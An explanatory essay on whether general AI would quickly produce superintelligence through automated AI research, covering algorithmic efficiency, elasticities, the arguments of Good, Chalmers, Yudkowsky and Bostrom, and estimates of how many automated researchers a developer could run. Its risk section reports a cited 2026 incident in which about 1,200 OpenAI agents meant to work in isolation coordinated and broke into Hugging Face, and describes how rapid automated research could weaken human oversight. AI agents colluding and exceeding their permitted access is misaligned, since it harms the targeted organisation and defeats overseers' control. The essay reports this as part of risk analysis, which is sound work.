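# Would general AI quickly lead to superintelligence? How to judge the argument from automated AI research

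## What AI research consists of, and what general AI and superintelligence mean

General AI is AI that can do most of the work that people do, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans in almost every field of intellectual work. According to a well-known argument, a general AI could take over improving AI, its improved successors would do that work even better, and superintelligence would arrive soon afterwards. The question is whether this argument is right, and whether "soon" would mean months, years or decades.

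Much of the answer depends on how companies build AI models and on what it means for one model to be better than another.

### How developers make and improve a model

AI research, in the broad sense, is all the work of making better AI systems: having ideas, writing code, collecting data, running experiments, training models and testing the results. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers make these models in two main stages.

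In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts the parameters slightly to make the prediction better. The prediction error, called the loss, falls as this process repeats over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training, in which the report includes techniques that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. More computing power for pretraining still helps. Pretraining needs text in bulk, while post-training needs good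 examples, or problems with a reliable way of marking the answers.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. The code for every step is on record, which makes it possible to see unusually closely what the research involved. The research organisation METR (2026) sorted the steps by the kind of idea behind them. One was an invention, a new optimizer (the rule that determines how far each parameter shifts) called Muon, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Many were more modest changes. For example, one contributor gained 30 percent by moving to a newly released software library, and another lowered one setting from 30 to 15.

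By METR's count, which involves judgement calls and some help from an AI assistant, shallow and moderately deep ideas account for a factor of about 21 of the total 31-fold speed-up. Techniques that contributors imported directly from papers and libraries gave a factor of 6.7, compared with 1.6 for techniques they invented during the contest. So at least some AI research is competent engineering with other people's ideas. It is harder to say how much of the research at leading companies is like that, because the contest covers only pretraining, on a model of about 124 million parameters, and its record contains only the ideas that worked. METR cautions that what matters above 100 billion parameters is likely to look very different.

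### Three uses of computing power

Failed ideas also use computing power, and in AI research they use a lot of it. Computing power, or "compute", has three uses. Training compute is used for the final run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas through small training runs and comparisons between designs, including runs that produce nothing useful. Inference compute is used to run finished models, either for customers or as assistants to the researchers.

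*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into experiments, defined broadly as any training that did not directly affect the parameters of a public product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues found no data on the inference compute that companies use in research. Such data would show how much of the research work AI systems are already doing.

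An AI system that does research uses compute in two of these ways. It needs inference compute to come up with an idea and write the code, and usually experimental compute to test the idea. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more compute for one leaves less for the other.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better software lets a developer reach the same result with less computing power. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, measures this. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so *A* doubles when the compute needed halves.

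Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* in 2026 is about 700 times its 2019 value. At that ratio, a training run that took a week with 2019 software would take about 14 minutes with 2026 software.

The definition of *A* is in terms of computing power, but 700 is a ratio of times. The time taken can fall by more than the computing power needed, because programmers can also get more operations per second out of the same chips. The figure probably comes from an analysis by Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's co-authors. METR gives his estimate as a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, which includes those gains. METR also gives a rival estimate by Hans Gundlach, who puts the fall in cost at about 75-fold. The two analysts nearly agree on the number of operations,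 which they estimate fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41. In the strict sense of *A*, the GPT-2 gain is therefore better taken as a few dozen-fold, and 700 as the speed-up on fixed hardware.

Cost figures measure software progress even less directly, because they also reflect cheaper hardware. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019 and says he can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall, but its closeness to 700 means little.

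A deeper problem with treating *A* as one number is that efficiency gains may depend on the scale of training. By an earlier estimate, pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from that period by removing them and measuring the loss in efficiency. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding innovations from the wider literature. Much of the rest, on their analysis, comes from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. A claim that software improved by a factor of *x* is therefore incomplete unless it gives the scale, and experiments on small models may miss the improvements that matter most.

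With that caveat, a company that doubles *A* can do with its existing chips what would otherwise have taken twice as many. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), likens better algorithms to a larger fleet of chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can grow while the number of chips stays the same.

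### Elasticity

Much of the argument concerns how strongly one quantity responds to another, such as how much faster *A* grows when companies put in more research effort, *R*. Research effort is the combined input from people, AI systems and experiments. Economists express such a response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed.

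Suppose the elasticity of the speed of software progress with respect to research effort is 0.5. One percent more effort then makes progress half a percent faster. For large changes the elasticity works as an exponent, so a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress 100<sup>0.5</sup> = 10 times as fast. That is a large speedup, but a tenth of what it would be if the speed of progress rose in proportion to effort.

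Cunningham and colleagues build their whole analysis from elasticities because elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If better software raises capabilities, and higher capabilities raise research effort, multiplying the two elasticities gives the effect of software on effort. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an elasticity need not stay constant. The hundredfold calculation above assumes that the elasticity is 0.5 over the entire range, and evidence from a period in which effort only doubled or tripled would not establish this.

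### General AI and superintelligence

Definitions of both terms vary, by enough to change the answer to "how long would it take?"

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system could meet this definition and still be of little use for improving AI. They do, however, expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. The definition of general AI at the start requires the ability to do AI research because the first step of the argument depends on it.

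Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only when an AI system can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. The cost condition matters because a system that did a researcher's job for fifty times a researcher's salary would be general AI in terms of ability but would replace very few researchers.

Definitions of superintelligence vary more widely. Genewein and colleagues require a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a system that reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. They specify a date because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise rise as technology improved. In the extreme case,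 humans could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it to do the task.

The definition at the start compares superintelligence with the best humans in each field, which is a lower bar than Genewein and colleagues' comparison with roughly an entire field at once. Both definitions exclude systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go and did nothing else. Both also leave a large gap between general AI and superintelligence. A system that performed at the level of a human expert in every field, but no higher, would fall in that gap, though Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no single person is an expert in everything. Two forecasters who put superintelligence two years and ten years after general AI may therefore agree entirely about the pace of progress but define superintelligence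 differently.

### Two measures of capability

To say how fast AI systems move through that space, one needs a scale. Two are in common use.

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI system attempt every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

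A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not, as people often assume, how long the AI system can work unattended. The system usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task collection. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

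The main weakness is that the tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and can be marked by a program. Most real work depends on context that a newcomer lacks, and much of it has no automatic marking scheme. Results also differ between fields. In a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

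The collection is also running out of tasks long enough to test the best systems, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. Lower values are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. A later correction of a statistical mistake lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). The trend across several years is much more reliable than any single value, because it spans several orders of magnitude and errors of this size barely affect it.

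The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 tests of AI systems, known as benchmarks, into one scale. It links the benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, individual benchmarks tend to become useless within one to three years as the best models approach full marks. No single benchmark can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests that it could also be used to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as automated AI research might cause.

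The method resembles the one by which examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In the formula that Epoch AI gives, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known scores.

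The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models carry information. In theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that does not make it equally useful for research. (When the index began, Epoch AI found that five points went roughly with a doubling of the time horizon, which at least gives a feel for the size of a point.)

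The ECI's main weakness comes from the benchmarks it is built on. Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the index overstate what those models can do. The index can also understate ability, because a highly specialised model may score low despite great ability in its own domain. A system that excelled at AI research and little else could therefore speed up AI progress a great deal before its own ECI score showed much sign of it.

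## Set out the argument as claims that can be checked

### Good's inference and its gap

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

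The step to better machines almost follows from the definition. But Good compared the machine with a single person, while thousands of people at a leading AI company design its models together. A machine cleverer than any one of them might still be a worse designer than the whole company. Running many copies would probably solve this problem, if they were cheap enough.

The main gap in Good's argument is that his premises give neither the size of each improvement nor the time it takes, so they don't justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent more capable, which designs one that is 5 percent more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's inference requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that there may be no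 explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a very demanding standard for superintelligence. His premises are:

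1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still expect decades between general AI and superintelligence. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps.

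He gives two main reasons for expecting AI at all. The brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

Going from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models all come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

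The last premise is Good's step, which Chalmers says depends on a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails in the series of shrinking gains above, which is Chalmers's own example. He defends the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it is one anecdote from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

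Whether gains count as proportionate also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't establish when superintelligence would arrive. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate premise, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware shortens thinking time, but it may do little to speed up an experiment or training run that already uses all the available chips.

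### Returns and waiting times

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recast proportionality as a question about investment. He asked how much more cognitive ability a system gets by reinvesting its existing ability in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he said that he intended no argument by analogy. In a reactor, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. Yudkowsky sorted views about AI in the same way:

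- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up without any sudden break. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months, so even the middle position is far from business as usual.
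- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. This is the view Yudkowsky defends. He argues that evolution didn't need exponentially more selection to get from early hominids to modern humans, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains.

The evolutionary evidence is indirect. It concerns brains that natural selection shaped, and engineers improving software may face quite different difficulties.

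The reactor also shows why returns alone don't determine the speed. Its *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,160 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). In Chicago this took two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late and the reaction could not grow without them. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, doubling would have been 1,200 times as fast, taking a tenth of a second. Likewise, predicting how fast AI will improve requires estimating both how strongly AI improves AI and how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time).

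Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the problem as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once the AI system supplies most of the effort, each improvement also raises the optimisation power. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, improvement becomes twice as fast. If both double, the speed doesn't change, and if optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance quadruples, the speed halves.

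The formula is a good way to organise the question but is not evidence for any answer, because recalcitrance can be set to fit any history unless someone measures it independently. Economists now try to measure the balance by estimating the returns to research effort, *r*, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to accelerate.

### The argument as six claims

Present-day versions of the argument start from companies with large data centres and are less about a single machine that redesigns itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. This mechanism would lead quickly from general AI to superintelligence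 only if six claims are true.

1. *General AI can do AI research.* The definition of general AI already includes this, so what matters is whether a system that can do most other jobs will be able to do this one too. Chan and colleagues think that AI may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. The claim would be false if AI systems came to do most other jobs but still could not, at the cost of a human researcher, take a project from the choice of question to a tested result.

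2. *Developers can run it in large numbers.* Training a second human researcher takes as long as training the first, whereas a second copy of a model needs only more chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Much higher running costs would defeat the claim, for example if a company could afford only as many automated researchers as it has human ones. So would evidence that extra copies mostly repeat each other's work.

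3. *Developers will use it for AI research.* Chalmers considered motivation the most likely point of failure, since people might lose interest in building such systems or actively prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. An enforceable limit on automated research that covered every leading developer would defeat the claim. A limit on one company would probably not.

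4. *The gains outrun the growing difficulty.* Better AI adds research effort, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If careful measurements put *r* below 1 for a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down even with no human left in the process.

5. *Neither compute, data, human-only tasks nor waiting time stops the process early.* "Early" here means before superintelligence. Any one of the four might be enough. For instance, the claim would be in serious trouble if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, if progress depended on data that only slow real-world trials can supply, if some essential research task stayed with humans, or if each generation needed a training run of several months that nobody could shorten. Yudkowsky's general reply to such obstacles is that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, can look for ways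 round them. That makes a bottleneck less likely to be permanent, but it doesn't show that a way round exists.

6. *The gains reach every field.* Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Chalmers replies that better designers need not be better at everything themselves, provided they can build systems that are. If AI systems made rapid gains in programming and mathematics over several generations while their performance in, say, biology or management barely changed, this claim would be in doubt. Hanson and the AI researcher François Chollet have raised objections of this kind.

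The argument needs all six claims to be true, so it can be doubtful even when each one is plausible. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 74 percent. These numbers only illustrate how sensitive the conclusion is to the probability of each claim. The calculation also treats each claim as simply true or false, although the failure of some claims would only delay superintelligence. For example, if each generation needs a long training run, the process might take years instead of months.

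None of the six claims depends on anyone trying to build superintelligence. Suppose a company wants to serve its customers more cheaply and asks its automated researchers to halve the cost of running its model. They succeed, and the company can now run twice as many of them on the same chips. It gives them the next task, perhaps building a better programming assistant, because its competitors are doing the same. Each decision makes commercial sense, and the AI systems don't need to want to become more intelligent. If all six claims are true, superintelligence could be a side effect of many decisions like these. To prevent that, a company would have to restrict the automated research itself, not just decline to make superintelligence its goal.

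### Four outcomes that people confuse

Part of the disagreement about this argument is over definitions. People use "recursive self-improvement" for almost any stage of the process, and METR lists several incompatible definitions along with who uses them. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, reserve it for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. Lambert, also on METR's list, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for some time by the loosest definition, but by the strictest ones it may be years away or never happen. The most useful definition for this question is AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, at any speed.

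Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and distinguish between outcomes that people tend to group under it. The weakest is a feedback loop, in which a technology contributes to its own improvement. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software. People still do much of the design work, so a feedback loop does not imply full automation.

Full automation does not imply acceleration either, because the work needed for each advance can grow faster than the AI workforce. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company and take six months to double algorithmic efficiency, *A*. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next one takes nine months and the one after that takes thirteen and a half.

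If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the doubling times are 6 months, 4.5 months, about 3.4 months and so on. This acceleration is self-sustaining because it happens without any growth in human researchers or computing power. If the times kept shrinking by a quarter forever, they would add up to 24 months, so the company would fit infinitely many doublings into two years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an argument with this structure in 1985.

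Progress can also accelerate without ending that way. Suppose every doubling also includes four months of training that extra researchers can't shorten, while the remaining research time starts at two months and halves each round. The first four doublings then take 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.25 months, and later ones get closer to 4 months without reaching it. Progress keeps accelerating but never exceeds one and a half times its starting speed. In two years, the company gets five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, whereas the previous example had infinitely many.

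Self-sustaining acceleration may also be temporary, and Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, the total would only halve. *A* would double once, perhaps very quickly, and then stop rising.

Physical limits rule out infinite growth. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then slowing as frictions take effect, though nobody knows at what point it would slow. Whether physical limits rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which cannot happen in a finite universe. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of progress into months or less, which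 might happen and could carry AI well past human ability before any physical limit mattered.

### Why speed raises the risk

Good said that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in an excerpt on Bookmate). Later writers often leave out this condition. If progress is fast, people have less time to find out whether the machine meets it.

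Chan and colleagues give three reasons why an intelligence explosion would increase the risks from advanced AI. First, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, leaving society less time to avoid them or adapt. The lost time would matter most where defence depends on slow physical work. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to one patient at a time while the virus spread by itself. Second, human oversight would weaken, because people who no longer did the research would lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems, and an AI system with harmful goals could pass those goals on to its successors. Third, a company or state with a modest lead could make it decisive before anyone else could respond, and rivals who expected this might act first.

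As evidence on oversight, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can act outside their instructions in large numbers, but not that faster progress makes this more common. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the dangers may be smaller than they fear. AI may surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in all of them, which would give more warning, and new technologies may still have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research.

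## Count the research labour that automated researchers would supply

The second of the six claims, that developers could run automated researchers in large numbers, is the easiest to quantify. Chan and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the amount of text a developer's chips can produce in a day by the amount an AI system produces in doing one researcher's daily work.

The unit is the token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads or writes at each step. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. For the researcher's day they rely on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5×10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So:

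$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

That is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the bottom of the range is hundreds of times the number at one company today.

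"Researchers" here means days of work. An AI system may work faster than a person and doesn't sleep, so fewer copies than researchers would be needed. If a system did a day's research in an hour, about 830,000 copies working round the clock would supply the 20 million days of work every 24 hours.

### Where the two numbers come from

Chan and colleagues follow the method of Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), which estimates the number of tokens per day in two ways. The first starts from hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from use. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and programmers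 who connect to the models directly added a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. The two estimates agree fairly well, and 10<sup>13</sup> (10 trillion) is a cautious figure by either one.

The number of tokens in a researcher's workday is much harder to estimate. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that took a human an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could have run between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches and gets a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

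Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of what a human brain uses gives only about 100,000 workers. So the count depends heavily on what you treat as equivalent to a day of human thought.

*Compute as People*, from caseymilkweed's personal newsletter, provides a rough cross-check. It estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 480,000 chips would supply about 2.9 million eight-hour days of work every day. This is reassuringly close to Epoch AI's median, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both draw on RE-Bench.

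### Correcting the count

The RE-Bench figure comes from 2024 models, which produced fewer tokens per task than later ones. The midpoint of GPT-5's range on a logarithmic scale is about 2.5 million tokens per workday, five times the RE-Bench figure, which reduces the result to 4 million researchers. The estimate of OpenAI's chips is from 2025 and is probably too low now, since the company's spending on compute had roughly doubled in the year before. But newer systems may use even more tokens on long tasks, and each tenfold increase would cut the number of researchers by 90%.

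The calculation already excludes training and experiments, because it includes only the 44 percent or so of OpenAI's compute that runs finished models. It does include the compute that serves customers. The second route counted their messages, so they were already using most of this capacity. If a company kept nine tenths of it for them, the rest would run 400,000 automated researchers. The company could run more, but it would lose revenue that helps to pay for the chips.

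(Experiments could roughly double the bill. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research tasks, puts the cost of one complete run at over $300 for the model and about $360 for the processor that the experiments ran on.)

Expert-level systems may also need more computing power to run than today's. The first one that can replace a researcher might be a much larger model or need much longer reasoning for each step. Nobody knows how much more computing power it would need, but a factor of ten would bring the number down to 40,000.

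The last correction could be the largest. The RE-Bench figure counts only the tokens that models write, but agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) also read tokens. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks, about 97 percent of all tokens were input, or about 33 read for each one written, because the software sent the model the full record of its work again at every step. If reading a token took as much computation as writing one, the total would be 34 times what the written tokens suggest. That factor is a pessimistic extreme, because developers can avoid much of this computation by storing and reusing the results of processing earlier text, and research may involve more writing per step than bookkeeping does.

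| Assumption, added to those above it | Divide by | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' central estimate | – | 20 million |
| GPT-5's token use per workday | 5 | 4 million |
| Nine tenths of inference compute stays with customers | 10 | 400,000 |
| Expert-level systems cost ten times as much to run | 10 | 40,000 |
| Reading a token costs as much as writing one | 34 | about 1,200 |

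The two factors of ten are illustrative but not extreme. The last correction reduces the workforce from about four times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at all the leading AI companies combined to less than the research staff of a single leading company.

Even so, that shortage might not last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial part comes from better software. If the cost of an expert-level system fell even 9-fold in its first year, 1,200 automated researchers would become nearly 11,000. A pessimistic count is therefore better evidence for a delay than for a permanent limit.

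### Duplicated effort

A thousand times more researchers would speed up progress by less than a thousand times, because some would have the same ideas and others would spend months on questions that a colleague's result was about to settle. The parameter λ measures this effect as the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to research effort. If λ is below 1, adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally.

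Suppose a company has 4,000 human researchers and λ is 0.5. With 4 million automated researchers, it would have a thousand times the labour, and progress would be about 32 times as fast (1,000<sup>0.5</sup>). With 40,000, it would have ten times the labour, and progress would be about 3.2 times as fast. The two workforce estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the resulting speeds differ by only a factor of 10. Errors in the count are therefore less serious than they look, which makes the value of λ more important.

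The value of λ is poorly known. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but say they are not aware of good evidence for any value. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. They also assume that labour drives half of software progress and compute for experiments drives the other half, so they take the square root of every gain in labour. The 30-fold increase in numbers then speeds up progress by a factor of 30<sup>0.6 × 0.5</sup> = 2.8, and the 30-fold increase in thinking speed by a factor of 30<sup>0.5</sup> = 5.5. The two increases together speed it up by a factor of about 15.

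The same 10<sup>13</sup> tokens could come from a huge number of slow systems or a much smaller number of fast ones. The smaller group would probably achieve more, because a fast researcher finishes one piece of work before starting the next and so doesn't repeat it.

Historical estimates of λ can be far higher. Chan and colleagues average figures for three subfields of AI and get 1.40, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. That could be true of a young field that doubles in size and gains better shared tools. With a thousand times as much labour, however, 1.40 implies progress about 16,000 times as fast, or a year's progress every 33 minutes, which is less time than many experiments take. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have validated such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that they may fail for very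 large amounts of labour.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Any fixed value of λ above zero has a version of this problem. Even with λ at 0.5, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

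Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology: the tools and methods that let researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results together. In symbols, with *P* for the amount of effort that these tools can handle:

$$\text{effective research effort} = \min(R,\ P)$$

If the company above could coordinate only 100,000 researchers, the other 3.9 million would add nothing. Its effective labour would be 25 times that of its human staff. At λ = 0.5, progress would be 5 times as fast, compared with 32 times without the cap.

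The ceiling has two main sources in AI research. One is that experiments take time. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't make each run finish sooner. Researchers also can't try every possible model at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible versions. The other is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can form different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

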